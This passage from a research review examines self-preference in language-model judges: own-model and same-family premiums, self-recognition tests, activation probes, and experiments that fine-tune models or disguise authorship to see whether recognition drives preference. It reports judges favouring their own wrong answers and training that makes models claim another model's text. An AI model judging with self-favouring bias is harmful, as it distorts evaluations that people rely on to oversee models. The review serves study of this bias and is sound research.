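Laurito and colleagues did not test whether each judge favoured its own text beyond this shared liking. Żatuchin tested this using their public counts, which cover 21,828 valid choices. The own-model premium was +1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for abstracts and +5.4 for films, and +1.9 for all three together. To see how often chance would produce a combined premium that large, Żatuchin reshuffled which judge counted as each writer's own. Of the 120 possible assignments, 17 gave a premium at least as large as the real one (p = 0.14). In 4 of 15 cases, the judge that liked a model's text most was the model itself, compared with 3 expected by chance.

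A small premium could still exist. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.8 to +4.6 points, and the design had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a premium of about 3.4 points. For comparison, the five judges' preference for GPT-4's product descriptions was 41 to 59 points stronger than the research assistants'.

If we treat every choice as a separate piece of evidence, the same counts give a clear positive result, with a pooled premium 3.9 standard errors above zero. Żatuchin rejects this analysis because the cells of the grid vary about four times as much as they would from random sampling of choices alone. When Laurito and colleagues ran the same pairing more than once, the share usually moved by about a point, but in one case (GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4's film summaries) it moved by 16. This variation between runs is a good reason to prefer the cautious analysis. More choices by the same five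 models would do little to reduce this noise, but a grid of ten models would have a 92 per cent chance of detecting a premium of 5 points.

Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and sells the measurements, and declares this as a competing interest. Whether models share one taste or each prefers its own prose determines whether a brand can write one text for all of them. The counts are public, so others can check the arithmetic. A bigger limitation is that all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

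An older grid gives a larger premium. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, gave a model a question and two passages, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one that a model had written as background. The grid covers questions for which only the Wikipedia passage led to the right answer. If G is the share of answers that follow the model-written passage and R is the share that follow Wikipedia, the score is

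(G − R) / (G + R)

which should be −1 on these questions. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 averaged +0.595 with passages they had written themselves and +0.447 with passages by the other models. The difference is an own-model premium of +0.148, which Żatuchin found to be the largest of the 24 possible assignments (p = 0.042). The scale runs from −1 to 1, so this is worth about 7 points in the share of answers, against 1.9 in the grid of Laurito and colleagues.

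In this experiment, however, a model's own passage is also likely to repeat what the model already believes. A model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will write a passage that names Sydney, and may later follow that passage because it matches this belief. Tan and colleagues partly tested for this by asking each model the questions without any passages and keeping only those where its answer differed from the answers in both passages. On those questions, GPT-3.5 still followed its own passage 68 per cent of the time and Wikipedia 13 per cent. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B averaged 0.63 with their own passages and 0.52 with each other's, compared with 0.63 and 0.50 on all the questions.

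Agreement with a prior belief therefore seems to explain little of the premium. But a model that writes a passage contradicting its own unaided answer probably had no settled belief, which weakens the test. Each pairing of models also had its own set of questions, which makes the pairings harder to compare. Some of the general preference for model-written passages came from how the Wikipedia passages were cut, not from who wrote them. The retrieval software had cut them to about 100 words, often in mid-argument, and when Tan and colleagues cut the model-written passages the same way, GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.75 to 0.48.

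The best evidence for an own-model premium in current models comes from the medical rankings in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. On average, judges ranked their own answer 1.22 places higher among eight than the other judges did, which put it above an extra 17 per cent of the seven competing answers. This bias is also a diagonal premium, because comparing each judge with the others removes the writer's general appeal, and a judge that ranks the answers cannot rank all of them highly.

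This premium is far larger than the one in Laurito and colleagues' grid, but the studies differ in too many ways to say why. The medical judges are newer, and they compare model-written answers only with one another. A general preference for model-written text can't favour one of these answers over another, so a judge's particular tastes may matter more. Of the patterns in these grids, only an own-model premium is literally a preference for "self", and even that would not show that a model recognises its own text.

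### Text from the same family

The eight medical models come in pairs from four developers, but the +1.22 premium does not show whether models favour only their own text or their sibling's too. In Tan and colleagues' grid, the preference largely extended to siblings. Among answers that followed one of the two passages, the models followed the model-written one about 80 per cent of the time when it was their own, 78 per cent when it was a sibling's, and 70 per cent when it came from the other family. Llama 2 7B leaned more towards passages by Llama 2 13B than towards its own. With only two families, this pattern could be chance (p = 0.17). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only siblings in Laurito and colleagues' grid, chose each other's text 2.2 points less than expected, but that estimate rests on two cells for each kind of text.

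*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) excluded answers written by the judges themselves. It used four families of open models from 2024 (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements.

Awuni and colleagues compared how often different judges backed the same family's answers, and found that every judge favoured its own family. The Yi judge backed Yi's answers 49.7 per cent of the time, while the other three judges backed them 42.1 per cent of the time, a gap of 7.6 points. The gap was also 7.6 points for Qwen, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. A simpler measure, which compares how often a judge backs its own family's answers with how often it backs the others, mixes preference with the strength of the answers. By that measure, Qwen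 favoured its family by 16 points and Yi did not favour its family at all, but Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. Across the four families, the simpler measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the answers.

The lift did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for length, similarity of style and the blind verdicts of two human annotators, who agreed on only two-thirds of the items. It shrank by 61 per cent on their measure when they controlled for how predictable each answer was to the judge. The average lift of 6.7 points also drops to 3.7 without one judge, Qwen. However, the method may understate the preference, because it counts a pair as a tie when a judge changes its verdict after the order is swapped, and the Gemma judge did this on 79 per cent of pairs.

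Judges that handle images show a similar pattern. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, four Qwen-based models tended to favour one another, with a positive bias in 9 of the 12 pairings. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, favoured its successors. It cannot have seen their text during training, so the preference presumably comes from something the models share, such as training data or style.

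These family preferences count as self-preference only if "self" means a whole line of models. They show that a judge does not favour only the text it wrote, but recognition could still play a part, because the judge might mistake a related model's text for its own.

In a study of medical examination questions, most models marked their own answers, and those of other models in their family, more generously than outside judges did. For *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five models fill the gap in 3,800 German flashcard questions, and nine models mark the answers right or wrong. They compared each judge's marks with the average marks that judges from other families gave the same answers. Four of the five models that judged their own answers were more generous to them, by 7.9 to 16.3 points, while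 Qwen3-4B was 4.4 points harsher. Judges were also more generous to the answers of a sibling, another model from the same family, in five of six pairings, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was 6.2 points harsher on Gemini 2.5 Flash than outsiders were. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites sibling lifts from this study of 6.6 points for GPT models and 11.5 for Gemma models.

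Like the raw marks in the medical study, these figures lack the b_j term, so they cannot separate favouritism from a judge's general leniency. Philipp and colleagues could correct for this by subtracting each judge's generosity towards unrelated models' answers. Style is unlikely to explain the lifts, because the prompt told the models to supply only the missing word or short term. Shared error is a more likely cause, as with the judge that accepts 54 for 7 × 8, because a sibling trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes.

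## Can a language model recognise its own writing?

The recognition account of self-preference assumes that a model acting as judge can recognise its own texts. The obvious test is to show a model two summaries of the same news article, one its own and one by another author, and ask which it wrote. However, a model can pass this test without any knowledge of its own writing.

Suppose a model is shown two summaries and has to pick the one it wrote. Its own is wordy and the other, by a journalist, is terse. Telling the two styles apart isn't enough to identify its own summary. If the model can also tell model writing from human writing, it can correctly pick the one that sounds like a model. This shortcut doesn't work when another model wrote the second summary, so the model then has to recognise its own style or find another shortcut.

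A model can pass some self-recognition tests by noticing a change in style, without knowing which style is its own. In one such test, from *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had one model write a story and a second model alter part of it, then asked the first model to find the altered part. Six frontier models did better than chance on 36,000 stories, by margins that varied widely with the pair of models.

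Other self-recognition tests can be passed by spotting AI writing in general. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed models an original text and its continuation and asked which they were more likely to have written. Models have recently become much better at spotting AI text. In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, the blogger n8programs ran a small test of 100 examples, on which GPT-4.1 scored 71 per cent and Claude Opus 4 scored 69 per cent in 2025. By early 2026, both the GPT and Claude series exceeded 90 per cent. A model this accurate could score highly when its writing is compared with a human's, even if it knew nothing about its own style.

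### Chance levels and answering habits

A model that guesses is right half the time when choosing between two texts and a fifth of the time when choosing among five. To compare tests with different numbers of options, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, assume that the model gives each answer a score drawn from a bell curve and picks the highest. The scores are centred on 0 for other authors' answers and on X for the model's own, so X measures its ability to recognise itself. A model with an X of 1 picks its own answer 76 per cent of the time from two options but only about 49 per cent of the time from five, although its ability is the same in both tests.

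When a model is asked whether it wrote a single text, it can score well without recognising its own writing. If it wrote 10 of 100 texts, it will be right 90 per cent of the time by always answering "no", and 10 per cent of the time by always answering "yes". *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by giving the model's own texts and everyone else's equal total weight, so that both habits score 50 per cent. Another solution is to compare the probabilities the model gives to "yes" for different texts. If it gives 0.92 for its own text and 0.90 for another author's, it has ranked the two correctly, even though it would answer "yes" to both.

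Length can also reveal the author, so some researchers trim all texts to the same length, even though a model may recognise its own writing partly by its wordiness.

### Claiming the best answer

Davidson and colleagues borrowed the idea of security questions, such as the name of a person's first teacher. They asked ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, to write questions that would help them tell their own answers from other models'. One model asked for a made-up entity with three unique powers, presumably because the choice would be close to random. Others asked for a poem or a count of the letter "e" in a sentence. All ten models answered the questions without being told their purpose, and the researchers removed any answers that named a model or company. They then showed each model two, three or five answers to a question, in shuffled order, and asked it to pick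 its own.

When asked which of two answers they had written, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 both usually picked Opus's. Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88 per cent of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30 per cent of the time. The same thing happened across the other model pairs, with weaker models claiming stronger models' answers as their own. The order of preference resembled public rankings of the models, except for GPT-4. The overall pattern stayed the same when the researchers asked which answer each model preferred instead of which it had written. Davidson and colleagues concluded that models pick the answer they think best, whoever wrote it.

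They also found questions on which some models picked their own answers more than 90 per cent of the time, often because the answers contained distinctive preambles, refusals or formatting. But no more than five of the ten models scored above 70 per cent on any one question, and models did no better on questions they had written themselves.

St. Amand and colleagues found the same habit in 21 newer models, the most recent from 2025. In their main test with pairs, a model's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points it had over the other author in Chatbot Arena ratings, their measure of strength. How often a model called its own text "mine" was also closely correlated with how often it called that text better. One rate explained 61 to 89 per cent of the variation in the other, depending on the kind of text.

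Judging quality does not fully explain the results, though. The researchers estimated how often each model would pick its own text from a pair if the other author had the same rating. The average was 60 per cent, and 21 of 23 model configurations were above 50 per cent. Qwen 3.0 80B reached 78 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1 72 per cent, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored 44 per cent. This is the best evidence that some models recognise their own text when the alternative comes from another model. It is still indirect, since two models with the same rating may differ on a particular task, and the study did not control for length or correctness.

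With single texts, the average at equal strength was only 54 per cent. A model has more to compare when it sees two texts side by side, and some of the disagreement between earlier studies comes from whether they used single texts or pairs. Panickssery and colleagues, for instance, reported that GPT-4 could recognise its own summaries, but they mostly tested it on pairs, and it did best when the other text was written by a human.

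### Naming the author

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested models on single texts and got much worse results. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Each model then answered two questions about every text.

The first question was whether the model had written the text itself. Always answering "no" would have been right 90 per cent of the time. The models' average accuracy was 82.1 per cent on the short texts and 72.3 per cent on the long ones, and none did better than 90 per cent. GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never said "yes", while GLM-4.5 said it had written nearly half of all texts. GPT-5 wrote in its reasoning that claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea", so it may have denied writing some texts partly out of caution.

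For the second question, the model had to choose the author from a list of all ten. Accuracy was between 10 and 11 per cent, and random guessing would give 10. The models named a GPT or Claude model in 94 per cent of their guesses about short texts and 97.7 per cent about long ones, although those families had written only 40 per cent of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. GPT-4.1 always named itself, so it was right only about its own texts.

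In their written reasoning, models often linked GPT and Claude with high-quality text, which fits the habit of judging by quality. The task also requires a model to know its own name and to believe that a model with that name exists. In one case GPT-5 reasoned that GPT-5 had not been released yet, which ruled out the right answer for any text it had written. Failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a model knows its own style.

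### Where knowledge of one's own style might come from

*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) tested whether the chat and base versions of Llama 3 8B, an open Meta model, could recognise their own writing. The researchers expected the base version to fail because it has had only pretraining, and they reasoned that a model learns how it writes during post-training. Shown pairs of texts, the chat version could tell its own text from human text in all four datasets, and from other models' text in three. But its own texts were usually longer, and it was using length as a cue. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, most of its success at telling its own text from other models' text disappeared. It could still tell its own text from human text, though usually less well.

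The base version failed to recognise its own writing. On two sets of news summaries, it used length as a cue but attributed the longer texts to another writer, when they were its own. It could tell the two styles apart but not identify which was its own. The chat version used the same cue correctly, perhaps because it had learned in post-training that it writes at length.

The chat version also did better than the base version on single texts. The scores here are the share of cases in which the model gave a higher probability of "yes" to its own text than to a human one, so chance is 50 per cent:

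| Texts | Chat version | Base version |
|---|---|---|
| CNN news summaries | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| BBC news summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Summaries and answers from Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of documents | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The Wikipedia result could be due to chance. Base models are also worse at answering direct questions of any kind, so the base version's failure may not be entirely due to an inability to recognise its own style.

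The chat version could have used perplexity to recognise its own text, which was more predictable to it than human text in all four datasets. But the correlation between perplexity and its answers was never above 0.16 and was usually in the wrong direction. In most cases, the model would have done better by choosing the text with the lower perplexity. This counts against the idea that recognition is only familiarity, at least for the answers of one small model.

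Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for the source of these answers in the network's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. They took 290 pairs of texts whose authors the model had correctly identified, and subtracted its average activations for the human texts from those for its own, which gave a direction in the space of activations. Adding this direction in the middle layers made the model answer that it had written every text, and subtracting it made the model answer that it had written none, so the direction changed the answers without making them more accurate. Applying it only to the text being read, and not to the answer, also changed the model's judgement. Adding it had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task, so it was not just pushing the model towards "yes", though subtracting it had a modest effect.

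A model's answer about whether it wrote a text can also depend on the character it is playing. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on about 30 one-sentence summaries per condition. The chat model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own summaries, and similar probabilities for the base model's summaries. It gave a probability near zero for human text and for famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, which are highly predictable to it because it has memorised them. So predictability alone can't explain its answers.

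G. also had the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, write summaries as a librarian, a pirate and other characters. In its default role as an assistant, the model identified the librarian's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of only 0.05. The same weights had produced both, so both count as the model's own outputs under the definition that Panickssery and colleagues use. When instructed to be a pirate, the model identified the pirate's summaries as its own more than it did in any other role. It was therefore recognising the voice of a character, usually the assistant that post-training had shaped.

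### Information that a model does not report

A model's activations may contain information about authorship even when its answers don't show it. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four small open models write short summaries of BBC articles, and recorded each model's activations as it read its own summaries and human ones. They trained a simple linear classifier on the averaged activations to tell the two apart. They scored the classifier by how often it ranked a random summary by the model above a random human one, so chance is 50 per cent.

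When the models were given the prompt with the original article, the classifier scored 99.8 to 100 per cent and a simple perplexity baseline scored 97.1 to 99.7. Without the prompt, the classifier still scored at least 98.6 per cent, but perplexity fell to between 32 and 52 per cent, so it separated these texts only when the model had the prompt. The 32 per cent was for Ministral 3 8B, for which the human summaries were more predictable than its own.

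Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, compared models' answers with their activations. They showed three models of about 8 billion parameters one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. The answers were right 39, 49 and 49 per cent of the time on average. They then used labelled examples to find the main patterns in each model's activations for its own texts and for other texts, and assigned each new text to the closer group. This method was right 83, 66 and 88 per cent of the time. For Qwen3-8B, its accuracy was 99.5 per cent when the other texts were written by humans, but only 66 per cent when they were written by Llama.

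In both studies, the researchers labelled the texts and an outside classifier told them apart. A classifier trained on another model's activations might separate the same texts just as well. The results show that the model contains information that distinguishes its own writing, but calling this "self-recognition" is generous, especially when the other author is always human, as in the study by Ardoin and colleagues.

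In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) provide better evidence that models process their own text differently from other text. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. Five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B did not show this gap, and neither did chat models of about 2 billion parameters. In chat models of about 70 billion parameters, the gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms).

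G. and Lindsey also asked Llama 3.1 70B to report whether somebody else had written the opening words of its answer. It could often tell, and they found that it did so by comparing the answer with a topic it had chosen while reading the question. When they altered the stored topic, the model's report changed. But when they applied only the part of this change that lies along the model's internal measures of surprise and entropy, the report stayed the same. The lower entropy and the model's report therefore depend on different mechanisms, so a model may process its own text differently without being able to report that it wrote it.

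*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model could recognise its own writing by checking the text against its earlier intentions. A model judging its own text in a fresh prompt has no earlier intentions to check against. It might still compare the text with how it would have answered the question, but it would then also mistake text from any model that would have answered the same way for its own.

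### Training a model to recognise its text

Training can improve self-recognition, as Panickssery and colleagues showed by fine-tuning models on their own summaries. St. Amand and colleagues trained three open models on small sets of labelled texts, then tested them in formats they had not trained on. Qwen 3.0 30B gained 56 percentage points at picking its own text from a pair, so it must have started at 44 per cent or below, choosing the other model's text more often than its own. Llama 3.1 8B gained 7 points and GPT-OSS 20B gained 2. Transfer between kinds of text was also uneven. After training on other material, Llama gained 54 points on safety questions and Qwen lost 28.

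The researchers also trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's text as its own, and the model did so in new formats and on new topics too. Evidently, training can make a model claim any style it can tell apart from others, whether or not the style is its own.

Training a model on other material can weaken its ability to recognise its own writing. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and two open models on narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice, that make models misbehave more broadly. In all but one case, the models' ability to pick out their own summaries fell to about chance. Training them to recognise their own summaries reduced the misbehaviour, but Tagade and colleagues leave open whether this recognition amounts to self-knowledge.

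The newest models in these recognition tests date from 2025. Models from 2026 are probably better at telling their own text from a person's, because they have become better at spotting AI text in general, but that is little evidence of whether they can tell their own text from another model's.

When a language model acts as a judge, "self-recognition" can mean only that it identifies authorship correctly more often than text quality, length and answering habits would explain. A model that scores well at telling its own writing from human writing may only be spotting model writing in general. If a classifier can identify authorship from a model's activations, that counts as recognition by the model only if the information also affects the model's answers or the scores it gives.

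## Does recognising a text make a model prefer it?

The recognition account holds that a model prefers its own text because it recognises the text as its own. Panickssery and colleagues tested this on summaries of news articles. They took 1,000 articles each from XSUM, which pairs each BBC article with a one-sentence summary written by a person, and CNN/DailyMail (CNN), which pairs each article with three or four lines of highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, a small open Meta model, summarised the articles in the same formats. The researchers removed bullet points and opening phrases to reduce clues to the author in the layout.

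Each model then judged pairs made up of its own summary and one by another model or a person. Two separate prompts, almost identical in wording, asked which summary it had written and which it preferred. The recognition and preference scores are the average probabilities that the model gave to its own summary, over both orders of presentation, so 0.5 means no lean either way. These were the scores before any extra training:

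| Judge | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5 per cent of the time and had the strongest preference for its own. Twenty people also compared the three models' summaries, as a check on whether quality justified this preference. They preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57 per cent of the time and to Llama 2's 63 per cent of the time, which was a weaker preference than GPT-4's. But Roytburg and colleagues later found that, in both datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged their own weaker summaries more harshly than other models' weaker summaries. Recognition may therefore have had little unearned self-preference to explain in these two models.

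When GPT-4 rated summaries one at a time, from one to five, its ratings showed signs of favouring its own, even though it did not recognise them as its own. Asked whether it had written a given summary, it gave "yes" an average probability of 0.04 for its own summaries and 0.20 for Llama 2's.

### Training models to recognise their own summaries

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could barely recognise their own summaries, so Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned them on 2, 10 or 500 pairs of summaries, each labelled to show which one the model had written. They report that both models exceeded 90 per cent accuracy after 500 pairs. They then asked the fine-tuned models which summary they preferred, a question the training had not covered.

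Models with higher recognition scores also had higher preference scores, and the relation was roughly linear. It carried over from one dataset to the other. After GPT-3.5 was trained on CNN summaries, its recognition score on XSUM rose from 0.54 to 0.76 and its preference score from 0.58 to 0.79.

Fine-tuning of any kind might have had this effect, so the researchers also trained the models on tasks that had nothing to do with authorship. These were to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the more readable one, to answer "1" every time, and to answer at random. These models fell on the same line, which the researchers take as evidence that no simple confounder explains the link. This is how GPT-3.5 scored when they trained and tested it on CNN summaries:

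| Training task | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognise its own summary (10 examples) | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Recognise its own summary (500 examples) | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pick the more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Pick the longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Pick the summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Always answer "1" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Answer at random | 0.50 | 0.50 |

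The control tasks can also be read as evidence against the recognition account. Training GPT-3.5 to pick the longer summary taught it nothing about authorship, but afterwards it gave its own summary a probability of less than 0.2 on both questions. This is probably because its own summaries were usually shorter and it kept picking the longer one whatever the question. All the prompts had the same layout and asked for a "1" or a "2", so a model could easily learn to give the same answer to every question about a pair.

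Recognition training could have worked the same way. A model that learns to pick its own summary when asked who wrote it may go on picking it when asked which is better, without judging it to be better. The recognition and preference scores would then be nearly equal after every kind of training, and for GPT-3.5 they were. Across 24 pairs of scores for its fine-tuned versions, the two scores differ by 0.03 on average and never by more than 0.10. These pairs leave out the versions trained to answer "1" or to answer at random, because a model that ignores the summaries will score 0.5 on both questions whichever explanation is right.

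Fine-tuning also made GPT-3.5 more confident, which can raise both scores without changing any of its choices. Suppose a model picks its own summary in six pairs out of ten. Its score is 0.52 if it assigns each choice a probability of 0.6, and 0.59 if it assigns each a probability of 0.95. Confidence alone can't explain a score of 0.96, but it could account for some of the smaller shifts.

The results for Llama 2 are too erratic to support either interpretation. After training on 500 examples from XSUM, its recognition score on XSUM was 0.45, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of over 90 per cent. Training it on only two XSUM examples raised its preference score for its own CNN summaries from 0.51 to 0.91, and training it to answer at random raised that score to 0.75.

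### Liking and claiming

A model might claim a text as its own because it likes the text, instead of liking the text because it recognises it. Davidson and colleagues found this pattern in weaker models, which claimed stronger models' answers as their own. St. Amand and colleagues found a close link between claiming a text and preferring it, but the link does not show which judgement comes first.

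Panickssery and colleagues tested one form of reverse causation, in which a model recognises its summaries because they are better. If fine-tuning had improved the models' writing, that might have raised both their self-recognition and self-preference scores. The researchers therefore had judges compare the fine-tuned models' summaries with the original models' summaries, leaving out the runs in which training had damaged the writing. The judges gave the new summaries an average of 0.46, a slight preference for the originals, so better writing is an unlikely cause. But the test did not examine how a model decides who wrote a summary, so a model could still be claiming whichever summary it prefers as its own.

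A third factor, such as liking a certain style, could also drive both answers. The best hint of this comes from Llama 2 before fine-tuning. The researchers used Kendall's τ to measure how well its confidence that it had written a summary tracked its confidence that the summary was better, across pairs of summaries. Kendall's τ is 1 when two measures put all cases in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. On XSUM, it was 0.73 for Llama 2 and 0.41 for GPT-3.5. Yet Llama 2 was guessing about authorship, with a recognition score of 0.51, so something other than knowing who wrote a summary must have led it both to call the summary its own and to prefer it. A habit of choosing one position may account for some of the link, since Llama 2 changed its preference in 89 per cent of pairs when the order changed.

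In the preprint, Panickssery and colleagues wrote that their experiments could support the causal hypothesis "without fully validating it", and in the published paper they describe the evidence as initial. They also distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. The first is that models that are better at recognising themselves have a stronger self-preference, and the second is that a model prefers a particular text because it recognises that text. Their experiments address only the first version, but explaining a judge's verdict by recognition requires the second.

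### Swapping the names

The same study tried to change what the models believed about authorship without any training. Panickssery and colleagues added a note after each summary naming its source, and in half of the tests they swapped the names. These are the preference scores for the model's own summary:

| Dataset | Judge | No names | True names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
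| XSUM | GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| XSUM | Llama 2 7B | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| CNN | GPT-4 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| CNN | GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| CNN | Llama 2 7B | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled with their own name when the labels were swapped. On CNN, swapping the labels made little difference, and GPT-4 still gave its own summary 0.89 when it was attributed to someone else. GPT-4 may have liked the text for reasons unrelated to authorship, or it may have recognised the summary as its own and ignored the label. The experiment can't separate these explanations because nobody asked GPT-4 who it thought had written the summary. Llama 2 favoured its own summaries much more when they were labelled than when they weren't, whether or not the labels were correct, so it was probably not responding to which name was on each summary.

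The XSUM result shows that a statement about authorship can change a preference, but not that GPT-4 infers authorship by itself when it reads unlabelled text. Adding the true names barely changed GPT-4's scores, which were 0.71 and 0.91 without them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing authorship reduced the medical judges' bias by about 8 per cent. If hiding authorship had been limiting the bias, revealing it should have increased the bias.

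### Training a model to claim another model's text

St. Amand and colleagues tested the effect of recognition training in a more realistic judging task. The three open models they had trained to identify their own text each ranked their own answers alongside other models' answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. After training on pairs of texts, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average than before, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions, although it picked its own text more often when choosing between only two.

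They did the same with the GPT-OSS 20B they had trained to claim Qwen's text, and with a Qwen trained to claim text by the larger GPT-OSS 120B. GPT-OSS 20B moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places, and Qwen moved GPT-OSS 120B's answers up by 0.33. Such training can evidently teach a model to favour another model's text, so it does more than strengthen whatever liking the model already had for its own style.

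The worry about GPT-3.5 applies here too, because the training rewarded the model for choosing Qwen's text, and that habit could carry over to questions about quality. Ranking many answers is less like the training task than choosing between two, which makes habit a less likely explanation. But the shift was largest when the training most resembled the judging task, as one would expect if habit caused it. The experiment also doesn't show whether the much weaker recognition found in untrained models affects how they judge.

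### Disguising the author

Panickssery and colleagues suggested rewriting a model's text so that the model no longer recognises it, then measuring its preference again. Shi Feng, one of those colleagues, later did this with Mahbub in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2026), using multiple-choice questions about long passages of English prose. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-V3, each chose an option and gave a short reason. Each then judged its own answer against another model's, in pairs where only one answer was correct. The researchers discarded verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

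Self-preference matters most in harmful cases, where the judge's own answer is wrong and the other model's is right. Across 6,669 such cases, picking the wrong answer had a correlation of 0.63 with the judge identifying that answer as its own. Pombal and colleagues likewise found that judges showed more self-preference on outputs they identified as their own.

A judge could produce this correlation without recognising its own wording. If it rates B as the correct answer, it may pick B both when asked which answer is correct and when asked which answer it wrote, because B is the answer it would have given. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the set-up with three of these judges and their control, only Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers, by 6.5 points. The other two leaned slightly the other way.

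For the first disguise, a model outside the panel replaced two words in the judge's reason with synonyms. Recognition fell, and accuracy in the harmful cases rose. Mahbub and Feng repeated the test with four more judges:

| Judge | Recognition before | Recognition after | Harmful-case accuracy before | Harmful-case accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3% | 7.1% | 26.8% | 33.5% |
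| Kimi K2 | 67.0% | 65.9% | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2% | 72.9% | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% | 42.8% | 60.6% | 63.9% |

Disguising the answers with synonyms removed only a small part of the bias. Three of the four judges still picked their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The drop in recognition also looks too small to explain the whole gain in accuracy. Mistral's recognition fell by 1.2 points, while its accuracy rose by 6.7. Even before the change, Mistral hardly ever identified its own answers, yet it chose its own wrong answers 73 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because the recognition figures cover all pairs, not just the harmful ones, but it suggests that the synonyms also affected the verdicts in some other way.

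Thirty annotators found no difference in quality between the original and altered versions of 500 answers, which suggests that the new words didn't make the answers worse. Judges also reacted more strongly to the changes in their own answers than to the same changes in other models' answers. The recognition and familiarity accounts both predict this. Mahbub and Feng took the idea of swapping words from software that detects AI text by measuring how sharply small edits change the text's perplexity for the model that wrote it. A synonym swap may therefore make a text both harder for that model to recognise and less predictable to it.

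Disguising a judge's own answer also makes the judge less likely to pick it when it is right. Overall accuracy still rose for six of nine judges, by as much as 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8 points. It had picked its own answers in 73 per cent of comparisons when they should have won 66 per cent, but because they were right more often than not, it had more correct choices to lose.

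The second disguise was meant to remove all differences of style by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer in its own words. This should have made recognition impossible, but recognition increased, and so did the preference for wrong answers. Mahbub and Feng concluded that without differences in style, a judge picks the answer it agrees with, both when asked which is correct and when asked which is its own. They doubt that anyone can eliminate self-preference, because a judge would have to ignore its own beliefs about what is correct. But if agreement drives both choices, agreement is the third factor, and the judge need not recognise anything. The result also fits poorly with the familiarity account, since a paraphrase in the judge's own words should have made the other model's answer more predictable to it.

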